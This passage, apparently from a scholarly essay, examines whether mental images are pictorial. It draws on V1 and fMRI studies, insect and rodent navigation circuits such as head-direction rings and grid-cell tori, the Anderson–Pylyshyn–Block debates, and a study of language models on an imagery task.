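Brain scans of healthy people also often provide evidence against a central role for V1 in imagery. Spagna and colleagues (2021) combined results from many fMRI studies and found consistent activity during imagery in the left fusiform gyrus, an area further along the visual system that helps recognise objects, but not in early visual cortex. A newer meta-analysis by Hawes and colleagues covers 46 fMRI and PET experiments. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* reports that in this analysis, spatial imagery activated areas towards the top of the brain, while object imagery mainly activated left-hemisphere areas including the fusiform and lingual gyri. The lingual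 gyrus contains part of early visual cortex, so this result is less clear evidence against a role for early visual cortex. The same article describes a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, in which information about an imagined orientation was stronger in part of the parietal lobe than in V1.

In *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) scanned ten people with ordinary imagery and ten with aphantasia while they imagined shapes, colours, words, faces and spatial relations. In the people with ordinary imagery, one region of the left fusiform gyrus was active whatever they imagined. In those with aphantasia, it was also active but less closely connected with frontal and parietal areas. Similarly, *Stronger Short-Term Memory, Larger Hippocampi and Area V1* cites a clinical study in which imagery required the left fusiform gyrus but not early visual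 cortex.

Meta-analyses could miss a picture in V1. They detect increases in activity that occur in roughly the same place in many people, whereas a picture could raise activity in some parts of V1 and lower it in others. The position of V1 also varies so much between people that Tootell and colleagues insist on mapping it separately in each person. But neither point explains how anyone could form an image after losing V1.

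Perhaps V1 contributes only when an image has to be very detailed. *Modality-agnostic decoding* suggests this to explain the conflicting scans, and it fits the 1999 study, since comparing stripes requires fine detail. *Stronger Short-Term Memory* mentions a 2015 study by Bergmann and colleagues, in which people with a larger V1 had more precise but weaker mental images. If so, V1 might sharpen some images, but a person could form an image of a bedroom good enough for counting the windows without it.

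### A scene in three dimensions on a flat sheet

Pylyshyn also argues that mental images have the wrong properties to be patterns on V1. The map in V1 is flat, and the layers of V1 don't correspond to distances from the eye, yet people can imagine, rotate and scan scenes in depth. The map also covers only what is in front of the eyes, and its contents shift whenever the eyes move. But people can imagine the wall behind them, and an imagined room doesn't shift when they look around.

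Pylyshyn also argues from Emmert's law. After someone stares at a bright light, the afterimage seems larger against a distant wall than against a nearby piece of paper, because it covers the same part of the retina in both cases. An image projected onto V1 should also seem larger against a more distant background, but Pylyshyn says that a mental image imagined over a scene does not.

He also suggests trying to read nine random letters, arranged in a three-by-three square, along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. This is easy when the letters are on paper but extremely hard when they are imagined. In a related experiment, Peter Slezak had people memorise simple figures that look like something else after a quarter turn. None of them could report the new appearance when they rotated the figures mentally, but they saw it at once when they drew the figures from memory and turned the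 drawings.

These results are hard to explain if mental images are nothing but pictures on V1. Kosslyn, however, puts information about depth and location elsewhere, and says images fade too quickly for people to examine them like drawings. Fading could explain the trouble with the letters, and also Slezak's results, since turning an image takes time. But Pylyshyn points out that other imagery experiments use much more complex images that don't seem to fade so fast, so pictorialists need to say in advance which images will fade and when.

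Pictorialists can also say that imagery works from memory back towards the early visual areas, so it needn't reproduce everything that happens to signals from the eye. This is plausible for Emmert's law. But Kosslyn's group supports its view with the finding that people find diagonal stripes harder to tell apart than vertical ones in imagery, just as they do in vision. Pictorialists can't reasonably count the visual effects that appear in imagery as support and dismiss the absence of others, unless their theory predicts which ones will appear.

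### Testing whether the brain reads the map

There is some direct evidence that the brain uses position in these visual maps. When experimenters electrically stimulate neighbouring points in the occipital lobe, people see spots of light in neighbouring parts of the visual field, where the map predicts, even with no light reaching the eye. So the rest of the brain takes activity at one place in the tissue to represent something at one place in the scene.

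Something similar might be possible for imagery. Suppose someone imagines a large H while a very precise pulse disrupts the patch of V1 that corresponds to the H's top left corner. If the activity there is part of a picture, the person should lose the top of the left upright and keep the rest. If V1 only holds something like "a large H", there is no reason for that corner to be affected more than the others. The 1999 study couldn't test this, because it disrupted a large area and measured performance on the whole task.

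Even losing one corner wouldn't rule out a list with a separate entry for each place, because damage can remove a single entry. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the brain's processes depend on which places are neighbours. They could have people scan from the hut to the lake on an imagined island while disrupting only a patch of V1 halfway between them, leaving the activity for the hut and the lake intact. This should delay attention's arrival at the lake if attention has to cross the map, but not if it can jump straight there.

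## Whether a map must be laid out in the tissue: direction and location in flies and rodents

In V1, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so it is hard to tell whether the brain needs that layout or merely has it. Animals' navigation systems are more informative. Some are laid out in the tissue like the space they represent and others aren't, so they can show whether a representation of space needs such a layout. They can't show whether mental images are pictures, because they mostly represent which way an animal is facing or where it is.

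### A compass in a fruit fly

The ellipsoid body is a ring of tissue near the centre of a fruit fly's brain. In some other insects it isn't ring-shaped, according to *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) recorded its activity while flies walked on a small ball floating on air, with their heads held still under a microscope. When a fly turned the ball, a bright stripe moved around a curved screen, as a landmark would seem to move if the fly were really turning.

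The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. Each neuron collects signals from one wedge of the ring, so Seelig and Jayaraman divided the ring into 16 wedges and measured their brightness about eight times a second. They usually saw one bright patch, or bump, about 80 degrees wide, which moved round the ring as the fly turned. To find the bump's position, they treated each wedge as an arrow pointing outwards and averaged the arrows, giving brighter wedges more weight.

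The bump followed the fly's turns closely but not perfectly. In trials with a stripe, the correlation between the fly's turning and the bump's movement averaged about 0.8. In flies that walked in the dark before seeing any stripe, it averaged 0.6, because small errors built up. When a fly stood still in the dark, sometimes for more than 30 seconds, the bump usually started again from where it had stopped.

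The bump works more like a compass needle than a picture of what the fly sees. Its position stands for a direction, and no part of it stands for part of a scene. A scene with many stripes produced a single bump of about the same width as before. Two identical stripes also produced one bump, which occasionally switched from following one stripe to following the other.

An inspector who saw a bump at the top of the ring wouldn't know which way the fly was facing relative to the stripe, because the same direction corresponds to different wedges in different flies. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025) describes changing this correspondence by stimulating one part of the circuit while the fly views a scene. So Block's point about knowing the system applies even when the activity forms a visible ring.

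### Head-direction cells and a ring in state space

Rodents have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points in a particular direction. Modelers often draw these cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction rather than by location in the brain. The real circuits are spread over several brain areas and don't form a ring.

Researchers can nevertheless find a ring in the way the cells fire. Suppose four cells prefer north, east, south and west, and each fires whenever the head is within 60 degrees of its preferred direction. The north and east cells fire together when the head points north-east, but the north and south cells never do. Someone who had only the recordings, with the cells numbered at random, would find that each cell sometimes fires at the same time as each of two others, but never at the same time as the third. Placing every cell next to its two partners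 produces a loop. This shows the order of the cells, wherever they are in the brain, but not which one prefers north.

For larger groups of cells, researchers use a state space, an abstract space with one axis per neuron, in which each pattern of activity is a point. Two invented cells are enough to show how this works. If θ is the direction of the head, let their firing rates in spikes per second be:

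- cell A = 10 + 10 cos θ
- cell B = 10 + 10 sin θ

At 0 degrees the point is (20, 10), at 90 degrees (10, 20), at 180 degrees (0, 10), and at 270 degrees (10, 0). The other directions fill in a circle of radius 10, so a full turn of the head moves the point once around the circle.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* applies this approach to recordings of head-direction cells in mice. The analysis found a ring without using any information about where the mice were facing, both when they were awake and during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that the position of the activity on such a ring gives the mouse's actual head direction while it is awake. The ring therefore carries the same kind of information as the fly's bump, although the cells are not physically arranged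 in a ring.

### Neighbouring place cells

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. If the hippocampus were laid out like V1, neighbouring place cells would respond to neighbouring places.

Neighbouring place cells in the mouse hippocampus don't seem to respond to similar places. In *Place cells in CA1 lack topographical organization of firing locations* (Slettmoen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), five mice explored boxes 80 cm square while a miniature microscope recorded their neurons. The researchers identified 6,519 place cells. A cell and its nearest neighbour responded to places typically 42.5 cm apart, compared with 42.0 cm for a cell and another chosen at random. A program also located a mouse just as accurately from a cluster of neighbouring cells as from the same number of scattered ones. It should have been less accurate with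 the cluster if neighbours responded to similar places.

Some earlier studies found that cells that are very close together respond to slightly more similar places than chance would predict. Slettmoen and colleagues note that light from one cell may have leaked into the measurements of the next in those studies, and that their microscope separates cells better.

They also moved the mice to a different box. The places that cells responded to shifted by a median of about 30 cm, compared with 7.5 cm when the mice returned to the first box. Cells that responded to places close together in one box often responded to places far apart in the other. So even if someone could rearrange the cells to match the first box, the arrangement would not match the second.

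The hippocampus does have an orderly layout of another kind, in which cells respond to larger and larger areas from one end to the other. An inspector who found this gradient would still not have a map of the places the cells represent.

### Grid cells and the torus

Each grid cell in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another.

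Suppose the pattern repeats every 50 cm. If a rat walks 50 cm along one of the pattern's axes, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate. The same happens along another axis, 60 degrees from the first. The module's states therefore wrap around in two directions, like a video game in which a spaceship that leaves the right edge of the screen reappears on the left, and one that leaves the top reappears at the bottom. Rolling that screen into a tube and joining the ends would make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

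Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested whether real grid cells behave like this. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and found six modules. Their analysis of rats foraging in an open box used between 65 and 149 grid cells from each module. It had three main steps:

1. They converted the cells' spikes into smoothed firing rates, so that each moment became a point in a state space with one axis per cell.
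2. They reduced this space to six dimensions, keeping those in which the activity varied most.
3. They drew a ball around every point, made all the balls grow at the same rate, and recorded when holes appeared and disappeared. This method is called persistent cohomology.

If a researcher records the two invented head-direction cells at 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, neighbouring points on the circle of radius 10 are 2 × 10 × sin 15°, or about 5.2, apart. The balls around these points touch when their radius reaches about 2.6, forming a ring with a hole in the middle. The hole closes only when the balls' radius reaches 10. Small gaps caused by noise usually close much sooner, so a hole that lasts this long suggests that the data form a ring.

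A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. Gardner and colleagues found exactly these four long-lasting features in all six modules, and each lasted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, even though the track distorted the cells' firing patterns across the floor. It appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

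The torus differs in shape from the floor. Two places 50 cm apart along an axis correspond to the same point on it, so the activity of one module doesn't distinguish them, much as a minute hand shows twenty past without showing the hour. Modules with different spacings can together narrow down the location. A single module therefore preserves only short distances, so it doesn't meet Kosslyn's condition that distances be preserved.

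### Why a layout is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a functional space is enough to make a representation spatial, head-direction cells show that a representation can be spatial without a matching layout in the tissue. As with the grid in Kosslyn's program, the cells could be scattered anywhere, as long as their connections and signal timing stayed the same.

A neat layout is not sufficient either. On a keyboard, Q is next to W, but this doesn't mean that the letters stand for neighbouring things. Likewise, a fly's brain could have a ring of cells in which one wedge triggered grooming, the next feeding and the next sleep. The distances between the wedges would represent nothing. Whether the relations between positions represent anything depends on whether the rest of the brain uses them.

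### Whether the ring is only in the analysis

This raises a problem for the rings and tori in state space, because researchers made those plots and the animal may not use anything that corresponds to them. Someone could put a camera on a slowly rotating post and plot each photograph as a point, with one axis per pixel. The points would form a closed loop because the view returns to where it started, but nothing in the camera would use that loop to track which way it is facing.

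*Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* acknowledges that such shapes in neural activity can be imposed by periodic inputs or generated by the network itself. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythms in neural firing play a key role in whether grid-cell data look like a torus. The shape therefore doesn't depend only on where on the floor each cell fires.

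Evidence from sleep weakens the comparison with the camera. A sleeping mouse isn't turning its head through a full circle, yet the activity of its head-direction cells still traces a ring. This suggests that connections between neurons help keep the activity on the ring. But it doesn't show that the ring represents anything, because an engine also goes through a repeating loop of states that isn't a map.

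Better evidence comes from moving the activity and watching what the animal does. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that the compass bump in flies can be moved by stimulating neurons that normally shift it when the fly turns. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, did this with flies that seemed to be holding a steady course. After the bump jumped, the flies typically turned in the direction that would bring it back by the shortest route, and it returned to its original position in 40 percent of trials. The result is modest, since there were only four flies and the bump did not fully return in most trials, but the turns were in the direction expected if the flies were correcting an apparent change of course.

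Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied a different bump, which represents the direction a fly is trying to go and moves from side to side in a structure called the fan-shaped body. When they suddenly rotated the virtual scene by 90 degrees, the compass bump moved by about 90 degrees and the goal bump stayed where it was. They then used a laser to place the goal bump at one of two positions about half the structure's width apart. If the full width covers 360 degrees, the flies' headings should have differed by about 180 degrees. In the 16 flies tested, the average difference was 166 degrees.

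The left and right edges of this structure are as far apart as possible in the tissue, but they must stand for almost the same direction. So flies seem to steer by a circle of directions even though the tissue representing those directions isn't arranged in a circle.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also identified a likely reader for the two bumps, a group of cells called PFL3. Their firing depends on both the fly's heading and its goal direction, and they send signals to the left or right side of the brain, where other neurons control steering. In the researchers' model, this circuit compares the two directions and signals a left or right turn. If the model is correct, the circuit uses the relation between two positions on the circle, as a reader of a spatial format should.

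A descriptionalist could propose a list of instructions instead, with one entry for every combination of heading and goal. With 16 directions for each, the list would need 256 entries, while a circuit that used only the difference between heading and goal would need 16. The experiment with two goal positions can't rule out the list. Moving the goal bump in small steps would be more informative, especially if the fly's heading changed by a matching amount each time.

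*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* provides less specific evidence from rodents. Silencing part of the hippocampus impaired the animals' performance when they had to use locations in the outside world, but not when they could use directions relative to their own bodies. This shows that the hippocampus matters for one way of navigating, but not that the animals use their place cells as a map. To test the torus more directly, researchers could push a module's activity from one point on it to another while a rat was walking to a remembered place. If the rat uses the torus to track its position, and the other modules don't correct the error, it should miss the place by a distance and direction that match the push. If it merely got lost, the torus might still be only a good summary of the recordings.

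## Whether behaviour can reveal format

Few researchers can move a person's brain activity from one chosen state to another and observe the effect, so psychologists have mostly had to infer the format of mental images from what people do and how long they take. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such evidence can't show whether mental images are pictures or descriptions, because a system with one format can behave exactly like a system with another if its processes make up for the difference.

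### How one format can mimic another

Anderson's argument starts from the point that a representation predicts nothing until someone says what processes act on it. Call the representation *R* and the process that changes it *P*. Let *f* be a one-to-one recoding, which turns each state of *R* into its own state in a new format, so that *f*⁻¹ can turn it back. A rival system starts with *f*(*R*) and applies *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹. It translates its state into the old format, applies *P*, and translates the result into the new format:

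*f*(*P*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*R*)))) = *f*(*P*(*R*))

The rival therefore always ends up with a recoded version of whatever the original has. If the original uses a process *D* to choose its answer, the rival can use *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹ and give the same answer.

Suppose one program stores the letter L as a three-by-three grid, with a 1 for each filled cell, and another stores it as a list of each filled cell's row and column. Both programs must rotate the letter a quarter turn clockwise.

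| | Grid, row by row | List of (row, column) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100, 100, 110 | (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) |
| After | 111, 100, 000 | (0,2) (0,1) (0,0) (1,0) |

The grid program moves whatever is in row *r* and column *c* to row *c* and column 2 − *r*. The list program could rebuild the grid, turn it, and list the filled cells again, as the formula says. It could also replace each pair (*r*, *c*) with (*c*, 2 − *r*) without making a grid.

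Models with different formats can also predict the same response times. Anderson describes one model that stores a tilted letter as a grid and turns it in small steps until it is upright, and a second that stores statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles. In the second model, a small turn changes only the statements about orientation. If both models turn the letter 10° every sixth of a second, both need 3 seconds for 180°, which matches the average speed Shepard and Metzler found. One objection is that the second model could add 180° to an angle all at once. Anderson replies that assuming small, slow changes to a stored angle is no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow rotations of a picture.

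### What the mimic would have to do

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it, because differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. He accused Anderson of five fallacies, including assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories and giving propositional models equal credit because they can account for data that support image models.

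Hayes-Roth's point about invertible functions is right for many descriptions. The phrase "an L on its side" fits many different grids, so a system that stored only the phrase would fail any task that depended on exactly which cells were filled. Behaviour can therefore rule out descriptions that leave out too much, but not a list detailed enough to rebuild the grid, which descriptionalists are free to propose.

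Speed is a more serious problem for the rival. If each translation takes 0.05 seconds, the two translations use up 0.1 of the 0.17 seconds available for a 10° step. If the steps are only 1°, each lasts less than 0.02 seconds, which is too short for even one translation. Anderson assumes that the rival can work fast enough. He accepts that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but says nobody knew enough to do so.

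The mimic that Anderson's proof guarantees also rebuilds the original grid at every step, because *f*⁻¹(*f*(*R*)) is *R*. A descriptionalist who relied on it would put the picture back in the head. Descriptionalists therefore need a shortcut like the one for the list, and the proof doesn't guarantee a simple one. Anderson says he has always found one in actual examples.

Even a simple shortcut may not copy everything the grid does. Suppose the grid program turns a letter 10° at a time and rounds each filled cell to the nearest position in the grid. A cell two places from the centre would move about a third of a place and round back to where it started at every step, while a cell four places out would move, so the letter would gradually lose its shape. A program that stored each point's angle and added 10° to it would not make this error. If people's images became distorted in the same way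 as the grid's, that would be evidence for a grid, since a descriptionalist would have to add the rounding purely to copy the errors.

Anderson is willing to use simplicity and efficiency as further tests, but they favour different answers. A single abstract format would be simpler, since one set of psychological laws could cover both words and pictures, but specialised formats are usually more efficient. His example is INTERLISP, a programming language that grew out of one whose only structure was the list. Lists could hold the same information as arrays and strings, but programmers added those structures because lists made some kinds of processing very inefficient. He thinks such tests might show how many formats the mind has, but not whether any of them is pictorial.

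The part of Anderson's argument that still holds is that response times test a format and a process together, never a format alone. Pylyshyn had said much the same, and Anderson quotes him as saying that the pair is the proper subject of analysis. But some pairs are much less plausible than others, and experiments can make them even less plausible.

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. He imagined researchers finding a grid on the surface of the brain that corresponded to a picture of an object, and he thought it would be unreasonable to doubt what they saw. Four years later, Tootell's photographs of monkey cortex came close to this, but they didn't show that the brain uses the pattern as a picture. So physiological data, like behavioural data, must be combined with an account of the process that uses the representation.

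He also sympathises with people who feel that the distinction between two formats becomes almost meaningless when every operation on one matches an operation on the other. This fits Block's view that format depends on the reader. If one program treats pairs of numbers exactly as another treats the cells of a grid, both are spatial in Kosslyn's functional sense, and it is hard to see why only the grid should count as spatial.

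### Why no border shows up in the brain

Block thinks behaviour can support conclusions about format, at least for perception. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Thought doesn't have to be any of these, though it can use icons, for example when someone works out whether a sofa will fit through a doorway.

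This view faces its own version of the No Seeum objection. If perception and thought are fundamentally different, one might expect to see a border between them in the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has said that scientists have searched for more than a century without finding boundaries there between thinking, feeling, remembering and other everyday experiences.

Block answers that a basic difference need not be a difference in location. Early computers kept data and programs in separate registers, but modern computers often spread both around and connect related pieces with pointers (stored addresses) instead of putting them side by side. The difference between data and programs is still real. He cites Jonas and Kording's study of the games console chip to show how hard it would be to find such a difference by inspecting the hardware.

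He also points out that psychologists often have to identify a category before neuroscientists can find it. Ewald Hering proposed in the nineteenth century that colour vision works through pairs of opponent colours. Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich developed the theory in the 1950s using behaviour and introspection. Researchers later found opponent cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex.

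Albert Newen used a 2016 brain study by Bracci and Op de Beeck to argue that there is no sharp division between perception and thought. People compared pictures of things such as animals, tools and musical instruments, which also varied in shape. Early visual areas responded mainly to shape and prefrontal areas mainly to category, but most of the brain showed a mixture. Newen concluded that there is a third kind of state between perception and thought. Block's computer analogy shows that this doesn't follow, since two kinds of representation could share the same tissue. But the analogy doesn't show that there are two kinds, so Block needs other evidence.

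### Tracking and mirroring

Block defines iconic representation in terms of what he calls analog tracking and mirroring, which has three parts:

- The representation changes when the thing changes, to a degree that depends on how much the thing changes.
- Changing the representation changes what it represents, again by degrees.
- Relations among the things have counterparts in relations among the representations.

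Tally marks and binary numerals show what the last condition adds. A tally for 8 is a tally for 7 with one more mark, so a larger number always has more marks. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so every digit changes, and the larger number has fewer 1s. Both systems can track the size of a growing crowd, but only the tally mirrors its growth in an obvious way.

This definition doesn't require a picture to have parts that stand for parts of what it represents. Block chose it partly because the brain seems to represent magnitudes such as duration and loudness in a way that mirrors them without such parts. For example, if a neuron's firing rate represents how long something lasts, a rate of 50 spikes per second doesn't contain a rate of 17 spikes per second as a part.

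Part of Block's evidence comes from Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. A version of this holds even for written digits. When people decide whether a digit is larger or smaller than 5, they are faster and more accurate with 9 than with 6. He takes this as a sign that they convert the digits into something like amounts.

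A digital process could produce the same result. A program that compares binary numerals from the left needs only one step to tell 9 (1001) from 5 (0101), but three steps to tell 6 (0110) from 5. However, it needs only one step to tell 8 (1000) from 7 (0111), which Weber's law predicts should be harder than either of those comparisons. Testing a wider range of numbers can therefore rule out this program, but a programmer could always write another that slows down for similar numbers.

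Block's most direct evidence about seeing objects comes from apparent motion, in which people see movement when two still displays alternate. In an experiment he takes from Nakayama and colleagues, white bars in one display were at right angles to those in the other. People saw the bars turn gradually through angles that were in neither display. But when the experimenters changed the depth cues so that the bars no longer looked like separate objects, people saw them move vertically without turning. Block concludes that the visual system represents objects in a way that mirrors real rotation. His explanation is natural, but a stored angle that changed in small steps would also pass through the angles in between.

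He also argues from imagery to perception. If imagery uses the same kind of representation as perception, and imagery is iconic, then the representations they share are iconic. This avoids assuming that seeing depends on inner pictures, but it needs independent evidence that imagery is iconic. Mental rotation provides some, as does an experiment by Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker. They showed people four dots for five seconds, removed them, and a second later showed an arrow. People had to say whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. When it did, their response times increased linearly with the distance between the arrow and the dot's former position. When the arrow came before the dots, distance made no difference.

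In a study by Kosslyn and Pennington, people memorised striped grids, turned them mentally, and imagined walking backwards until the stripes blurred. Diagonal stripes blurred at shorter imagined distances than vertical ones, as they do in real life. Nobody told the participants to use imagery or to scan anything, so the result is harder to dismiss as obedience to instructions than the result of Kosslyn's imagined island study. Another group read a description of the experiment and couldn't predict the result. This is a problem for Pylyshyn's explanation, although he could reply that people's knowledge of the effect is tacit.

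### Remembering a colour without its orientation

E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn think perception uses icons for some purposes and language-like representations for others, including representing objects. They expect icons to be holistic, meaning each part represents several properties at once, as in a realistic painting. If people can forget one property of an object and remember another, then on this view they weren't storing the object in an icon.

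Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez (2011) tested whether people forget an object's colour and orientation together or separately. They showed people five coloured triangles, pointing in different directions, for 1.2 seconds. The screen then went blank for 0.9 seconds, and five boxes appeared where the triangles had been, one of them filled. People reported the colour and orientation of the triangle that had been in the filled box's place by moving a cursor to a point on a wheel for each feature. The experimenters varied which feature people reported first. People very often remembered the colour without the orientation, or the orientation without the colour.

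In another experiment, people saw five rectangles of different heights and widths. After the same delay, they saw a marker where one rectangle had been and chose its match from four options. One had the right height and width, one only the right height, one only the right width, and one neither. This time people rarely remembered one property without the other.

Green and Quilty-Dunn take the triangle result to show that people store the features of an object as separate symbols. But Block points out that the rectangle result would then show the opposite. He uses a distinction from psychology between integral properties, such as height and width, which people can't attend to separately, and separable properties, such as colour and orientation, which they can. Someone who remembers a street sign remembers properties of both sorts, so the question of whether the whole memory is holistic has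 no clear answer. He concludes that holism is a poor test of whether something is an icon.

Block seems right about this. The triangles show that people can store colour and orientation separately, but the stores could be two spatial maps, as Clarke suggests. Green and Quilty-Dunn need evidence beyond separate storage to show that people use language-like symbols.

### The case for language-like perception

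Green and Quilty-Dunn also appeal to experiments in which people track about four moving objects at once, even while the objects change colour, shape or size. They argue that if a representation continues to refer to the same object while its record of the object's features changes, part of it must refer to the object without describing it, much as the word "that" does.

Block replies that a representation can refer to an object without containing a special symbol for it. A map of Hollywood refers to Hollywood because of how people use it. Similarly, a mind could store the belief that grass isn't green by including "not" in a sentence, or by putting "grass is green" in a separate box for things it disbelieves. He concludes that one system can often do through processing what another does through format.

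This is a good reply, but it resembles Anderson's argument and weakens Block's own evidence. If processing can do what a pointing symbol does, it can also make a stored angle change gradually. Block has better grounds for saying that iconic perception is possible, and often the simpler explanation, than for saying that all perception is iconic. He says that his evidence doesn't conclusively rule out the mixed view. For example, people notice a target faster when it is on the same object as a cue, and this advantage shrinks if part of the object's outline is missing. Block thinks such gradual effects don't fit a sharp difference between icons and symbols, but a symbolic system could store numbers that vary by degrees.

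Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defended language-like perception in a 2023 paper on the language of thought. Mandelbaum (2024), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, a review of the book, lists six properties that they think such languages tend to have:

- separate parts;
- parts that keep their identity in different roles, as "Mary" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John";
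- a structure that applies predicates to things;
- abstract contents;
- availability for many kinds of inference;
- logical operators such as "not" and "or".

Mandelbaum suggests that vision may have its own language, with only the first four or five properties. This is partly a reply to what he considers Block's best argument, that people can think that something is brown or green but can't see it as brown or green. If vision's language has no "or", we would expect this. Mandelbaum also thinks that Block confuses what people experience with what the visual system processes. He says that we don't see probabilities either, but perception still uses them.

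Block doubts that perception represents probabilities at all. He describes a study in which pea plants divided their roots between pots with steady and fluctuating supplies of nutrients. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the fluctuating pot when they were scarce. This is a sensible way to handle risk, but plants have no nervous system and presumably no symbols for risk. So a visual system that behaves as if it used probabilities might not represent them. Similarly, a system can respond the same way to brown and green without having a symbol for "or" that joins them.

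The two sides also disagree about how to interpret very fast recognition. Potter and colleagues (2014) found that people could detect a familiar kind of thing among twelve pictures shown for 13 milliseconds each. Mandelbaum thinks that vision itself produces concepts such as "bird", which would help explain the speed. Block notes that the effect disappeared at 13 milliseconds in a later study that followed the pictures with lines and edges. Mandelbaum replies that it returned at 27 milliseconds with geometric patterns and at 53 with coloured lines, which is still very fast. These results suggest that people classify what they see quickly, but they don't show what format people use to do it. The program that matched the H against stored letters, for example, compared grids and needed a label only for its answer.

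Mandelbaum says that he and Block agree far more than they disagree, and differ over how much of perception is iconic. That description of their dispute would fit Green and Quilty-Dunn's mixed view better than the claim that vision has a single format.

### Language models on an imagery task

The arguments so far depend on how people perform tasks. Some tasks seemed to support pictorialism more simply, because it was hard to see how anyone could do them without a picture. In a 1989 study by Finke, Pinker and Martha Farah, people imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left, and attached a capital J to the bottom. They then had to say what the result looked like, which was an umbrella, though nobody had mentioned one.

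McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave this task to large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly on text. They used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones so that the models couldn't have read the answers during training. The new items had two to four steps each. A hundred people each did 15 of the 60 items. They heard recorded instructions, which identified letters in the form "B, as in Bravo", and weren't allowed to draw.

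Since an item can have several good answers, 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b joined to a d, even after the researchers told them not to. McCarty and Morales therefore rated every answer themselves and averaged their ratings with those of the other raters.

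| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with an image generator | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro beat people by a statistically significant margin. McCarty and Morales report that o3 did too, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 they set to correct for multiple comparisons. All the open-weight models did worse than people.

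GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 3.35 with a lot of it. McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that the models relied on language, since they reason by producing more text. But extra steps would help almost any method, including one that used text to update an internal grid. When McCarty and Morales asked some models to generate an image at every step and use it, o3 did worse and the others didn't improve. This is weak evidence against pictures, because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and a wrong image can mislead the model using it.

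The results weaken the inference from success on the task to pictures in people's heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would succeed 90 percent of the time with pictures and only 10 percent of the time without them. If we started at even odds, success would raise the probability of pictures to 90 percent. If people without pictures would instead succeed 80 percent of the time, success would raise it only to about 53 percent. But a language model's performance without pictures is a poor guide to a person's. The models have seen far more text than anyone could read, and they can write out long chains of intermediate steps, while people in the experiment had to keep everything in mind.

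The human results are more relevant. One of the hundred participants had aphantasia, according to a questionnaire, and had the fifth-best result on the task. Across the group, people with more vivid imagery did no better. One person is very little evidence, and might have had unconscious images. But the lack of a correlation suggests that vivid experience doesn't make people good at the task.

McCarty and Morales also consider that the task may require spatial imagery, which represents where things are, more than object imagery, which represents what they look like. People with aphantasia often do well on spatial tasks. If the task does depend more on spatial imagery, a model might succeed by working out a spatial layout from text, and that layout could meet Kosslyn's conditions for a functional space without looking like anything.

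It isn't clear, then, that the models did the task without pictures. Their input and output were text, but that doesn't show what format the network used in between. The companies that make the best models don't publish their designs, and a model that has also learned from images could have acquired non-linguistic ways of representing shape. McCarty and Morales infer from the low cost of running the models that they weren't secretly generating images. That may rule out a hidden drawing program, but not a pattern of activity inside the network that later steps use as a grid.

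## What full access to an artificial neural network shows about its format

Researchers who suspect that a language model uses an inner grid can, if they have the model's files, record every activation and weight, repeat a run exactly, and set any activation to any value. Nobody can do these things with a brain. If the researchers still disagree about the model's format, it can't be because they have missed part of the medium.

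An activation is the output of one unit, the artificial counterpart of a neuron. In an ordinary layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function σ to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer does the same with these outputs.

### The order of the units

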